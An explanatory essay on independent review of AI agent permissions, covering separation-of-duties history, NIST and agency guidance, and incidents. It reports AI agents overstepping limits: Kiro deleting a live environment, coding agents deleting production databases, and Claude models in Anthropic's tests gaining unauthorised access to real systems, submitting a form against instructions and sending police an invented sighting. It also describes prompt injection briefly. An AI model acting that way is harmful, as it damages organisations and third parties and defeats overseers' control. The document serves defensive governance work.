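# Independent review of high-impact AI agent permissions

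## Agent permissions and separation of duties

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it act on systems as well as produce text. A chatbot can draft a refund email, while an agent with access to the mail server and the payment system can also send the email and pay the refund. What an agent can do depends on both the model and the access an organisation has given it. Independent review of that access means that someone other than the person requesting a new permission decides whether the agent gets it.

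An agent's permission boundary is the full set of systems, data, tools and actions that it can technically use. An instruction to leave the payroll database alone does not change that boundary if the agent still has a working password for the database.

### Where an agent's power to act comes from

An agent needs an identity before it can interact with other systems. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, used "principal" for the entity to which a system grants authorisations and which can therefore be held accountable. In 2026, six government cyber agencies from five countries applied the same idea to agents in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, recommending that developers build each agent as a distinct principal with its own keys or certificates. If an agent uses an employee's account instead,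 the logs show only the employee.

Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens the agent uses to prove that identity. Anyone who obtains one can act as the agent. The agencies warn that theft is easiest where organisations leave keys unchanged, share them between agents or store them badly. The agencies prefer credentials that expire when the job ends.

Tools are the functions that the surrounding software offers to the model, such as searching a mailbox, updating a record or running a command. Some tools can only do something narrow, like changing a customer's address, while a shell runs any command typed into it and so can do nearly everything the machine allows. Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026) show the effect of this breadth in *AuthorityLens*, using OpenCode, a coding agent with a "Build" setting for doing work and a "Plan" setting for preparing it. Plan blocks the ordinary file-editing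 tool but leaves the shell available. Of the 599 consequential outcomes that the researchers listed, the agent could bring about the same 537 in either setting.

Network access determines which outside servers the agent can send data to and receive text from. Incoming text is a hazard because it may contain a prompt injection, which is text that makes the agent follow an outsider's instructions. For instance, a phishing email might contain instructions that lead an email-monitoring agent to download malware.

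Finally, many agents load skills, which are packages of instructions, often with scripts, for doing a task such as preparing a monthly report in the house format. The instructions are added to the model's input, and any scripts the agent runs can generally use the access the agent already has. A skill source is a repository, registry or publisher from which an agent is allowed to load skills.

### From the model's output to a changed database row

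Suppose an online shop runs a support agent, and a customer writes to say she has moved. The software around the model, often called the harness, sends the model her message, the shop's instructions and a description of each available tool. The model produces text in an agreed format, giving the name of a tool, such as "update address", followed by her customer number and new address. The shop's records have not changed at this point.

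The harness reads that text, recognises a tool call and compares it with its rules. The harness is an enforcement point, meaning software outside the model that allows or refuses an action. It may run the call, reject it, or hold it until a person approves. If it runs the call, the tool's code connects to the database server, presents the agent's credential and sends a command to update one row. The server then separately checks whether the credential is valid and whether its account may update that table. If both checks pass, the server writes the new address and reports that one row has changed. The harness adds the report to the model's input, and the model produces a reply to the customer.

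The server in this example receives a credential and a command, but no information about the customer's or the model's reasons. If the account also has permission to delete rows, a delete command will also succeed unless the harness stops it first.

Some systems check an agent's entitlements only once, at start-up, and reuse the result. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical support agent built this way, in which an attacker has compromised a third-party scheduling component. The agent still relies on its old authorisations, so the attacker reaches account-management functions that should have required a fresh check. The agencies recommend checking the agent's entitlements at every request.

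### Four kinds of boundary change

A boundary change is any change that widens what an agent can reach or do. The four kinds that matter most here are new credentials, tools, network access and skill sources. For example, issuing an agent the credential it needs to correct a customer's address is a boundary change, but using that credential to make the correction is not.

High-impact action authority is permission to take actions that could cause large or hard-to-reverse harm, such as deleting records, moving money or changing access rights. The six agencies also give system resets and network egress (sending traffic out of the organisation's network) as examples. The shop's agent would gain this authority as soon as it received a refund tool with no upper limit.

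Sensitive data access lets an agent read data whose disclosure or misuse would cause serious harm, such as health records, credentials or customer files. Agents often have this access because their permissions are broader than their tasks require. For example, a calendar bot may be able to read everybody's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. Read access can also allow more than reading, because an agent that can read a stored key may be able to use it.

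Production write access is the ability to change the live systems and data that users depend on, rather than test copies. The tool and command may be identical for both, with only the server address and credential differing. In another of the agencies' hypothetical cases, an organisation gives a patching agent broad write access to the file systems of company devices. An insider asks the agent to install a patch and also clean up the firewall logs, and it does both because its permissions allow it to.

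Trusting a new skill source is harder to recognize as a permission because the approval also covers material the publisher has not yet written. The dangers the agencies list for third-party tools also apply to skills, though the agencies do not discuss skills by name. Attackers publish malicious tools under names that resemble legitimate ones, and software that loads new packages while running is exposed to untrusted code.

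One request can belong to several kinds at once. For example, a password for reading and editing live patient records gives both sensitive data access and production write access. An agent's access can also widen without a request, through a configuration error or a role the agent inherits by accident. The usual standard for any of these changes is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task requires, and only for as long as the task requires it.

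### Standing grants and per-action approvals

Permissions also differ in how many actions a single decision covers. A standing grant covers many later actions without fresh approval, while a per-action approval covers one specific action and is given just before it runs.

In the "Full Access" setting of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the user gives permission once and the agent then proceeds without further review. In "Ask for approval", the agent can take some actions freely but must get the user's consent before others. Chen and colleagues checked both settings against their list of 599 outcomes, including deleting a file outside the agent's workspace and reading a credentials file. Under Full Access, the agent could bring about all 599 alone. Under Ask for approval, 597 were still possible, but 279 of them needed both the user and the agent.

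The choice of setting therefore barely changed which outcomes were possible, but it did change how many parties had to take part. Even under Ask for approval, the cautious setting, the agent could still produce 318 outcomes alone, so that setting still contains a large standing grant of permissions. These figures count possible outcomes in particular versions of the product and weight them all equally. They don't measure how often an outcome would occur or how bad it would be.

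Neither term specifies who approves. The user who clicks "approve" in a coding agent may well be the person who set the task. An independent reviewer is an approver who did not request or build the change, does not report to the requester and can refuse the change. Such a reviewer might examine a standing grant before it takes effect, and a requester might approve a hundred separate actions with little scrutiny.

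### Separation of duties

Separation of duties means dividing a sensitive operation so that no single party can request, approve and carry it out. Chen and colleagues illustrate it with a bank that wants to compensate a client. A case handler with no access to payments can't compensate the client, while one with direct access can pay alone. With separated duties, the handler can only request a payment and a separate reviewer can only approve one, so every payment requires both of them.

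In computing, the principle goes back at least to 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder included "separation of privilege" among eight design principles for protecting stored information. *Separation of Duty in Role-Based Environments* (Simon and Zurko, 1997) traces it to R. Needham's observation in 1973 that a mechanism requiring two keys is more robust than one requiring a single key. No single accident, deception or breach of trust is then enough to defeat it. Later writing on the subject deals mostly with fraud, but accident and deception matter for agents because an agent can do damage by error or through prompt injection without anyone inside the organisation being dishonest.

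David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney applied the idea to commercial computing in 1987. They wanted to protect integrity, meaning that records are correct and stay correct, and they relied on two mechanisms. The first, the "well-formed transaction", lets people change protected data only through programs that someone has certified as safe for that data. The second, separation of duties, divides each operation into parts and gives each part to a different person. A computer cannot check whether the goods on an invoice have reached the warehouse, so the organisation relies on several people to each confirm one part of the operation.

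The Clark-Wilson model puts this into practice with a list of which programs each user may run and which data those programs may touch for that user. It also forbids anyone who certifies a program from running it, although Simon and Zurko point out that the model keeps no record of who the certifier was, so the security administrator had to remember. The shop's "update address" tool resembles Clark and Wilson's certified program, since it lets the agent change a record in one approved way. Clark and Wilson's paper prompted specialists to meet for three days that October, according to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*.

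### Static and dynamic separation

Under static separation, no one may hold both roles. In Simon and Zurko's example, anyone eligible to be an Order Creator is barred from being an Order Approver, and vice versa, on every order. Li, Tripunitara and Bizri, in *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, define the aim as requiring a minimum number of users to cooperate before they have all the permissions a sensitive task needs. A static rule for agents might bar everyone on the team that builds them from the group that approves their permissions. This is easy to enforce because the system only has to compare two membership lists.

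Static separation also fits real offices badly. *Some Conundrums Concerning Separation of Duty* (Nash and Poland, 1990) describes a purchasing department where clerks enter invoices, purchasing officers verify them and supervisors authorise payment. Static separation would confine each group to its own step. In practice, an idle officer helps to enter invoices when there is a backlog, and a supervisor may verify a complicated one. Nash and Poland observed, however, that officers never verify invoices they entered themselves.

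Dynamic separation formalises that practice by barring anyone from playing both roles on the same item. Sandhu (1990), in *Separation of Duties in Computerized Information Systems*, applied it to cheques. A clerk prepares a voucher, a supervisor approves it, and a different clerk issues the cheque. Any clerk may prepare some vouchers and issue cheques for others. To enforce this, Sandhu attached a history to each voucher. The history starts as a list of steps with the role allowed to perform each one, and the system replaces each role with a person's name as the steps are carried out. Once the first line reads "prepare: Tom", the system will reject Tom's attempt to issue that cheque.

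By 1997, "dynamic" separation of duties covered several rules. The simplest one that Simon and Zurko list only stops a person from being active in both roles at the same time, so on its own it would let a clerk create an order and approve it later. Nash and Poland's rule prevents this by allowing each person only one transaction per item, but it also forbids some harmless second steps. Simon and Zurko's own proposal, history-based separation, depends on what a party has already done. A person may hold roles that together cover the whole task, but may not perform every step of it on the same item or group of items. The system therefore needs a record of who did what to which item.

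The history-based rule and Nash and Poland's rule have the same effect on a task with two steps, request and approval. If the task has a third step, the history-based rule would let one person perform two of the three, but Nash and Poland's would not. For agent permissions, either rule would let two engineers approve each other's requests but not their own. Related items also need care, because an engineer may have a stake in a request that someone else made. Sandhu would stop a supervisor from approving cheques on an account the supervisor had opened, and an engineer who publishes skills is in much the same position when approving a request to trust the repository that holds them.

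Both 1990 papers allow for times when the right person is absent. Nash and Poland warned that if the rules stop work while someone is at lunch, staff will break them, for example by borrowing passwords. They proposed letting a second authorised person take over an earlier step, much as someone might cross out a signature and sign instead, so that two people are still accountable for the result. Emergency access differs in that it allows action without prior approval during an outage, with the exception recorded and reviewed afterwards.

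### Requester, reviewer, implementer and auditor

Separation of duties for a boundary change involves four roles. The requester is the person or team that asks for the change, such as the support manager who wants the shop's agent to pay refunds. The reviewer examines the request and accepts or refuses it. The implementer makes the change by creating the credential or editing the rules at the enforcement point. The auditor later compares the agent's actual access with the access the reviewer approved. Sandhu's clerk, supervisor and second clerk correspond to the first three roles, and the auditor can inspect the archived vouchers.

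It is less obvious how separation of duties applies to the software itself. Sandhu considered an early version of this problem, in which programs made the approval decision themselves. Some argued that one program could prepare, approve and issue a cheque, provided that its programmer did not use it in production. Sandhu disagreed and proposed three programs, with a rule that no one programmer could modify all of them. The duties to be separated were then writing and installing the programs, rather than running the steps. An agent's behaviour is less fixed than a cheque program's because the model selects actions as it goes, but people still choose the agent's tools, credentials and skill sources. An organisation can apply Sandhu's rule to those choices, so that no one person controls all of them.

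Organisations can also divide duties among agents. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest roles such as "Orchestrator", "Reader" and "Actuator", with clear limits on each. However, adding agents does not always increase separation. In Codex, agents started by the main agent inherit its permissions, so each becomes another party able to do the same things alone. By contrast, Google's Gemini CLI has an optional second model that reviews actions before they run. Chen and colleagues found that, in the tool's most permissive mode, turning this reviewer on raised the average number of parties needed for an outcome from 1.013 to 1.993. A careless reviewer would raise this count as much as a careful one.

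The six agencies would also prohibit agents from modifying their own privileges. An agent that could do so would be the requester, reviewer and implementer of the same change.

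## Why one person's approval is not enough

In December 2025, part of Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, went down after engineers let an AI agent make changes to a live system. Amazon and the Financial Times disagree about how serious the outage was and what caused it, but both say that someone had more access than intended.

### The AWS outage of December 2025

The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that a system used by AWS customers had been interrupted for 13 hours in mid-December. Four unnamed sources told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make certain changes, and that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment". According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of their operator and gave them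 the same permissions. The engineers did not need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally have required. The newspaper also described a second outage, involving another Amazon coding assistant, Amazon Q Developer. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that both outages were "small but entirely foreseeable".

Amazon replied that the cause was user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a named set of permissions that a person or program takes on to do a job). It said the disruption affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their AWS spending, in one of the company's 39 geographic regions, and that no customers had contacted it about the interruption. It also called the claim of a second event affecting AWS "entirely false". These points don't contradict the 13-hour figure, since a minor service in one region can be down for a long time. Amazon called the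 event brief without giving a duration. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* pointed out that Amazon also neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted a production environment.

Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer involved had "broader permissions than expected". In its public statement, Amazon didn't say who set up the role or who, if anyone, approved it. Before the role took effect, a second reviewer could have asked why the job required the power to delete a whole environment. This check would have worked only if the reviewer looked at the role's actual settings, because a misconfigured role can differ from the one requested. Later, a second reviewer could have refused the deletion itself.

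By default, Kiro asks for authorisation before taking any action, and users configure which actions it can take. But the user who gave Kiro the task is also the one who authorises its actions, so this step adds no independent review. After the outage, AWS added staff training and mandatory peer review for production access. It is unclear from Amazon's statement whether the peer reviews the role, each use of it, or both.

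### The sign-off dispute of March 2026

A month later, Amazon's retail business was in a similar dispute about code changes. The Financial Times reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer to sign off all AI-assisted changes. Amazon already had code reviews, so only the AI-specific requirement was new, according to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*. An internal briefing had linked a "trend of incidents" to AI-assisted changes, among other causes. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, adds that the Financial Times saw two versions of a document prepared for the meeting about the outages, and that someone had deleted the reference to AI from the later one.

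Amazon denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. It said that only one of the recent incidents involved AI, when an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and that none involved AI-written code. Amazon accepted that its systems had let the engineering team's error have a broader impact than it should have. A spokesperson also denied that every AI-assisted change needs senior sign-off, in a statement to Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*.

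Business Insider, working from internal documents, described a different rule. According to NDTV's summary, Amazon was starting a 90-day "code safety reset" on roughly 335 systems that directly affect customers, and engineers would need two people to review their work before changing any code. If so, the rule depended on the system's importance and applied whether or not the engineer had used AI, so Amazon could truthfully deny having an approval rule for AI while still adding reviewers.

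The same documents described two outages. One, on March 2, led to about 120,000 lost orders, and Amazon's Q assistant reportedly played a part in it. The other, on March 5, led to 6.3 million lost orders after someone deployed a production change without using the formal documentation and approval process. Amazon says that only one incident involved AI, so the March 5 outage apparently didn't. The documents show that engineers could bypass the approval process, but they don't establish that a reviewer would have spotted the problem on March 5.

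### Deleted databases and open connections

Coding agents have also deleted production databases. In July 2025, an agent made by Replit, a company whose software builds applications from plain-language requests, deleted a customer's production database. TechTarget mentions the Replit incident alongside the AWS outage. In 2026, a coding agent deleted a production database in the PocketOS case.

A reviewer can prevent a deletion like this without predicting what the model will do, by checking whether the agent's credential lets it reach and delete live data, and whether the task requires either ability. If the agent is building a new feature, a test copy of the database is often enough. When a developer working alone has no colleague to ask, the tool vendor's default settings matter a great deal.

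Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found a different kind of faulty access in its own safety testing. Before releasing a model, it measures how well the model can attack computer systems, using simulated targets and with some of the usual safeguards switched off. This is safe only if the model can't reach real systems. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on July 30, 2026, disclosed that models had reached the internet during these tests and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic found this in six of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed. In the most serious incident, the model reached a database containing several hundred rows of production data.

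Nobody had knowingly approved internet access for these tests, and according to the prompts, the models had none. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that built the test environments, had left the connection open without either company knowing. A second reviewer who read only the prompt might well have approved the test. Trying to reach an outside website from the test machine would probably have revealed the fault. Anthropic likewise lists careful checks of every internet path before testing among the measures that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely.

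Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) says the company had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment. Anthropic has since asked outside partners who test models with reduced safeguards to verify that configuration before every evaluation. The post also mentions a separate incident in which testers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave a Claude model internet access and it took unauthorised actions online. Checking whether the connection was open would not have helped, because the testers already knew it was.

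In September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident from its own tests, which dated from January 2026 and involved the same partner and another environment wrongly connected to the internet. This kind of fault had therefore gone unnoticed for about six months. In July, the company had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. It now concluded that the models had also tended to disregard evidence that the systems were real, and had been willing to take harmful actions to finish a task. It still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. The new finding makes the decision to grant access more important, because the testers could not rely on the model to stop when it reached a real system.

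A further disclosure on October 9 covered a wider range of tests, including some meant to use real websites. *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* (ITmedia) reports that one model was told to fill in a form without submitting it and submitted it anyway. The same model sent a police tip line an invented sighting in an unsolved murder case, but the tip was classed as spam before it reached investigators. Anthropic judged the real-world effects to be minor, but it decided to cut internet access for all internal evaluations until it had confirmed that its safeguards and monitoring worked. When a test uses real websites on purpose, a reviewer has to ask whether a copy of the site would be enough, since an agent can practise filling in a police form without being able to send anything to the police.

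### Blind spots, speed and accountability

The main reasons to have someone other than the requester approve an agent's access are that the requester may miss something, may be in a hurry, and may leave nobody clearly answerable for the decision.

People who want an agent to do a job naturally think about what the job needs. They test the agent by checking whether the job gets done, but an agent with too many permissions will pass that test as easily as one with the right permissions. The AWS engineer's role could have worked well every day before the outage. A second person can help by starting from what the agent could do and working back to what it should be able to do. They are much less useful if they share the requester's assumptions. Anthropic and Irregular were separate companies, yet neither caught the open connection.

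The requester also gains the most from a quick approval. If the support manager at an online shop gets broad access for an agent today, the agent can start work immediately and the manager won't have to request another permission next week. If something goes wrong, much of the harm falls on customers and on the staff who have to restore the data. James Andersen, an analyst at Moor Insights & Strategy, told TechTarget that developers under pressure to deliver faster "end up giving the AI a bit too much latitude".

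A SonarSource survey cited by TechTarget suggests that people skip checks even when they see a need for them. Of the 1,100 developers surveyed, 96% said they did not trust AI-generated code to be functionally correct, but only 48% said they always checked it before adding it to the project's recorded code. SonarSource sells code-scanning software, so it has an interest in this finding, and the survey was about code rather than permissions. But a developer in a hurry has the same reason to skip a permission review. The delay that review causes is a drawback, but the person requesting a permission is badly placed to weigh that delay against a risk that other people will bear.

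After an incident, records that lead back only to the engineer using the agent can be misleading about who was responsible, as Amazon's two explanations of the AWS outage show. "User error" suggests that the engineer did something wrong, while "broader permissions than expected" suggests that whoever set up the role may have made the mistake earlier. A separate approval records who asked for the access, who agreed to it and exactly what they agreed to, so the organisation can tell whether someone misused a reasonable permission or the permission was a mistake from the start.

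Adding a second person can also make responsibility unclear if each assumes the other has done the checking. A misunderstanding like the one between Anthropic and Irregular is easier to miss when neither side is clearly responsible for checking. Anthropic wrote afterwards that many factors had contributed, but that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". The equivalent for a permission request is to record who must test the agent's actual access, as well as who must sign.

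### One grant, thousands of actions

A role like the one at AWS gives standing permission for many actions, and a risk that looks negligible for one action can become very large over a month.

Suppose an agent takes 6,000 actions a month, or about 200 a day, and each action has a 0.05% chance of causing harm, which is 1 in 2,000. These figures are illustrative and don't come from any measurement. Someone approving just one action would be accepting a 0.05% risk. The chance that any one action is harmless is 0.9995, so the chance that all 6,000 are harmless is 0.9995 to the power of 6,000, or about 5%. The chance of at least one harmful action is therefore about 95%:

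1 − (1 − 0.0005)^6,000 ≈ 0.95

On average there would be three harmful actions a month.

This calculation assumes that every action carries the same risk and that one failure does not change the chance of another. Real failures often cluster, because one wrong setting or prompt injection can affect many actions in a row. Suppose the agent still averages three harmful actions a month, but they always come in batches of 30. A batch would then occur about once every ten months, so the chance of any harm in a given month would fall to about 10%. But a month with a batch would have at least 30 harmful actions. The 95% figure is best read as a warning that small risks add up, and a real agent's figure could be quite different.

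A reviewer can change these numbers before the agent starts work. If the task will take only a day, limiting the grant to that day's 200 actions reduces the chance of harm from 95% to about 10%, under the original assumptions. If the agent needs the full month, removing the most dangerous permissions might cut the risk per action to a tenth of what it was, lowering the monthly chance of harm to about 26%. The requester could make the same changes, but has less reason to look for them.

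Asking for approval before every action would not be an easy substitute for reviewing the standing grant, because someone would have to make 6,000 decisions a month. The review is a single decision that can rule out a type of harm for all 6,000 actions.

### Amazon's objection

Amazon argued that the December outage could have happened "with any developer tool (AI powered or not) or manual action". If so, it may seem unfair to treat the outage as evidence about AI agents.

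Amazon's argument has a good precedent in the company's own history. In 2017 its cloud storage service, S3, suffered a major outage that involved no AI agent and that King (2017), in *Here's Why Amazon's Cloud Suffered a Meltdown This Week*, blamed on a typo. According to Amazon's account, as reported by Fortune (2017), an authorised employee had run a command from an established playbook while investigating a slow billing system. The March 5 retail outage is another example, if Amazon's account of it is right.

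But the argument also largely supports reviewing access. If a misconfigured role caused the outage, then checking the role could have prevented it, whether a person or an AI was using it. Amazon seems to have drawn a similar conclusion, since it made peer review mandatory for production access. Kyler Middleton, a principal software engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget, "AI or not, that likely shouldn't have that much access without peer review."

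Despite this objection, an agent can be riskier than a person with the same role, even if both make mistakes at the same rate, because it can take many more actions. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, and one or two outages are too few to show whether they are. At the illustrative rate of 1 in 2,000, an engineer who took 100 actions a month on live systems would have about a 5% chance of causing harm that month, compared with 95% for the agent taking 6,000. An engineer may also go for years without thinking of using an unnecessary permission, whereas an agent trying to finish its task may use it on the first day.

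Amazon's argument is more persuasive against rules that apply only to AI. According to the Financial Times, Kiro had the same permissions as the engineer operating it. A review limited to permissions granted directly to agents would have missed the engineer's role, the source of the excess access.

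## Deciding which changes need a separate reviewer

Few existing rules require a second person to approve an AI agent's access. The closest laws cover other subjects, such as financial reporting and facial recognition. Security standards are more relevant, but they let each organisation choose which duties to separate, and the most specific recommendations for agents are voluntary. Most organisations will therefore have to write their own rule.

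### Laws and standards that already apply

Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as one that recognises faces in a crowd, before an organisation acts on it. Some police, migration, border control and asylum uses are exempt. The duty starts on December 2, 2027, later than first planned. It covers what people do with a system's output, so it would not require anyone to review an agent's new database password.

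In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 makes the managers of public companies responsible for the controls behind their financial reports. *Control 2.8*, a February 2026 page from an openly published framework for governing AI agents in financial firms, lists separation of duties in financial systems as a requirement of sections 302 and 404. The sections themselves are about certifying and assessing a company's controls, which usually include separation of duties. They matter for an agent that can post entries in the accounts or approve payments, because a fault in its access could make the reported figures wrong. They would not normally apply to an agent that only books meeting rooms.

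The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) is an industry standard, not a law, that card companies impose by contract on businesses that handle card data. Version 4.0.1, as reproduced in WithPCI's *Requirement 6.5.4*, requires a business to separate roles and functions between production and pre-production environments, so that only reviewed and approved changes go live. A coding agent that writes payment system code in the test environment and also holds the credential for releasing it fills both roles. In a small business where one person has to do several jobs, extra procedures that keep that person accountable can meet the same goal, according to the note to version 4.0 that Securitm reproduces.

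The most detailed rules are in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), a catalogue from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Several of its entries call for a second person, including narrow ones on deleting backups and wiping storage media. The three below bear most directly on an agent's permissions, and NIST left them alone when it amended the catalogue in August 2025:

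- AC-5, "Separation of Duties", has an organisation identify the duties that different individuals should perform, write them down, and set up system access to match.
- AC-3(2), "Dual Authorization", requires two authorised people to approve certain privileged commands or other actions before they run.
- CM-5(4), also called "Dual Authorization", applies to changes to system components. NIST expects both people to have the skill to judge whether the change correctly implements what was approved, and holds both accountable for it.

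In each case, the organisation decides which duties, commands or components the rule covers. AC-5 applies to individuals, including the people who request, approve and make a boundary change. NIST's entries on access enforcement and least privilege cover the agent itself, because they apply to "processes acting on behalf of users". CM-3, the entry on ordinary change control, has the organisation review proposed changes and consider their effect on security and privacy. It doesn't require the reviewer to be independent, and for new systems and major upgrades NIST suggests that organisations consider including developer representatives on the board that approves changes.

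The US government has made parts of the catalogue mandatory for federal systems outside national security. NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* sets out which parts apply to low-impact, moderate-impact and high-impact systems. An agency rates the harm from a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, and the worst of the three ratings sets the system's level. Separation of duties is in the moderate and high baselines, but dual authorisation, AC-3(2), is in none of the three, so agencies can choose whether to add it. It may have been left out because NIST describes it as a way to reduce the risk from insiders, and the baselines don't address insider threats.

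An agency with a moderate-impact system must therefore separate some duties under AC-5, unless it documents a good reason for dropping the control. But the baseline doesn't specify that giving an agent a credential is one of those duties. The agency could separate purchasing from payment, formally satisfy AC-5, and still let a single engineer approve an agent's access.

Other public bodies have adopted the control. Tarleton State University's *AC-5* requires separation of duties for high-impact resources and tells information resource owners to keep a list of individuals with administrative or special access. An agent with an administrator account belongs on that list, but an owner could easily omit it because the list is of individuals. *Control 2.8* warns that checks of security group membership may not apply to a service principal, the kind of account that software uses to sign in, because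 it has its own credentials and belongs to no user group. The framework recommends auditing those accounts separately.

NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* describes planned versions of NIST's catalogue for single agents and for groups of agents. (The project changed its name after a September 2026 executive order told federal departments to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".) As of October 20, 2026, the project offered a concept paper and an outline for predictive models, but no version for agents.

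### The six agencies' guidance of May 2026

The closest thing to a government position on agent permissions is guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate, CISA and the NSA in the United States, and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance is advisory and covers far more than approval. The agencies group the risks of agents under privileges, design and configuration, behaviour, structure and accountability, and recommend how to design, develop, deploy and operate agents. They want organisations to manage these risks within their existing security processes. For boundary changes, that suggests adding agents to the access-request process that staff already use.

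The agencies recommend that system designers or operators, rather than the agent, decide when an agent needs human approval. An agent that could class its own action as harmless could skip the approval, whether by mistake or because of a prompt injection. Much the same is true of a person requesting access. If the support manager at an online shop can avoid review by labelling a request "low risk", whether the review happens depends on the same judgement it was supposed to check.

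The agencies also advise classing an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. Correcting a customer's address has a low impact and is easy to reverse, even if mistakes are fairly common. Deleting the only backup of the customer database may be very unlikely, but it would do great harm and nobody could undo it. They give no scores or cut-off points for combining the three, but they say human approval is particularly important for actions that either have a high impact or are difficult to reverse.

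Some recommendations are firmer. Besides barring agents from changing their own privileges, the agencies would stop them from passing tasks to other agents without approval, unless the delegation has an expiry time and a record of who granted what. A request to delete logs or audit records should wait in quarantine until a person has reviewed it. (For actions with moderate stakes, the agencies would accept approval by several agents.)

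Most of this advice concerns approval of single actions, but it also applies to standing permissions. If an action is serious enough that a person should approve it each time, a standing permission removes all of those approvals at once, so granting it deserves at least as much scrutiny as any one of the actions.

The agencies also tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. This is hard to reconcile with their advice on high-stakes actions, since an organisation that kept to low-risk tasks would seem to have no high-stakes actions to approve.

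One explanation is that a low-risk task can lead to a high-risk action. For example, an agent tidying up old files might delete a folder of signed contracts. This fits with the agencies' call for controls that stop an agent approved for low-risk tasks from moving on to riskier ones by itself. Another explanation is timing, because the agencies advise organisations to start with low-risk tasks and increase an agent's access and autonomy in stages. They also acknowledge that agents already work in critical infrastructure and defence and support mission-critical functions, and the organisations running those agents need advice too.

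The agencies don't choose between these explanations, which lead to different decisions for a reviewer. If approval is only a backstop for low-risk agents, a reviewer should refuse a request for standing permission to move money. If agents can earn more access in stages, the reviewer could accept the same request after the agent has worked well with less access. The second course is reasonable, but it departs from the agencies' plain advice on low-risk tasks, so the reviewer should record why the benefit justifies granting the access and should not count the existence of an approval step as a reason.

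### Three ways of sorting changes by risk

AWS's *AGENTOPS06-BP03 Establish SME-driven validation and business approval workflows* sorts changes to an agent into three tiers. Tier 1 covers minor edits to prompt wording and adjustments to logging, which need only automated tests. Tier 2 covers new tool integrations and changes to prompt structure or model parameters. These also need peer review. Tier 3 covers increases in autonomy, new categories of tool, a different model and changes to guardrails. These need approval from several people, including a technical lead and a business owner. Automated tests run first in every tier, so nobody spends time reviewing a change that fails them.

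AWS argues for tiers of review because a light check on every change would give a new tool no more attention than a reworded sentence, while requiring a signature for every change would make requests pile up and lead people to bypass the process. AWS also warns that approvers without written criteria make inconsistent decisions. It suggests approving low-risk changes automatically when an approver doesn't respond, and sending riskier ones to a backup approver.

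These tiers are a useful start, but they leave gaps for permissions. A new tool is in Tier 2 unless it belongs to a new category, so an agent that already has one payment tool might get a second, with no spending limit, after peer review alone. The tiers don't mention production write access, new credentials or skill sources. AWS also doesn't require the Tier 3 approvers to be independent, and the technical lead and the business owner may both be eager to launch. Because the tiers cover changes to agents, they might not have caught the excess access in an engineer's role that led to AWS's outage in December 2025.

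*Control 2.8* instead bases its requirements on who uses the agent. A personal agent (Zone 1) needs no separation of duties. A team's shared agent (Zone 2) needs the team owner's approval, and its creator can't be the approver. For enterprise agents (Zone 3), including customer-facing ones, four different people must create, review, approve and deploy the agent.

The number of users is a poor measure of what an agent can do. A payroll clerk's personal agent may be able to read everybody's salary if it signs in with the clerk's account, while a customer-facing agent that can only give opening hours would need four people. NIST's baselines take a third approach and sort by the potential harm to the system as a whole. That would catch the payroll agent, but it would put a harmless change and a dangerous one in the same class whenever both affect the same system.

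A permission rule has to be based on the access being granted. The kind of system and the number of people affected still matter because they help determine how much harm that access could do.

### A decision table for boundary changes

The table below sorts requests by what the new access would let the agent do, how much harm that could cause and whether anyone could undo it. It is a starting point for an organisation to adapt to its own systems, not an official standard.

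"No review" means a written rule already allows the change, although automated tests still run. In an ordinary review, a colleague, who may be on the requester's team, checks the request. An independent review requires a reviewer who had no part in the change and doesn't answer to the requester. "Refuse" means nobody may approve the request as written, but the requester can submit a narrower one.

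| Boundary change | No review | Ordinary review | Independent review | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-impact action authority | The agent drafts the action, and a person with existing authority carries it out | Small, recoverable actions with a limit on each one and on the daily total | Larger payments, deletion of important records, changes to other accounts' access | Power to change its own privileges, unlimited payments, deletion of audit logs without human approval |
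| Sensitive data access | Public or invented data only | Internal data whose disclosure would do little harm | Health records, customer files or credentials | Access to a whole database of such data when the task needs a few records |
| Production write access | Writing to a disposable test copy with no connection to live systems | Live content of low value, with a tested way to undo changes | Live customer records, databases or system settings | Live access when a test copy would do, or deletion rights with no tested backup |
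| New skill source | No new source: the agent loads a skill the organisation has already approved | An in-house repository of written instructions without scripts | An outside publisher, or any source that supplies scripts | An unidentified publisher, or permission for the agent to add sources itself |

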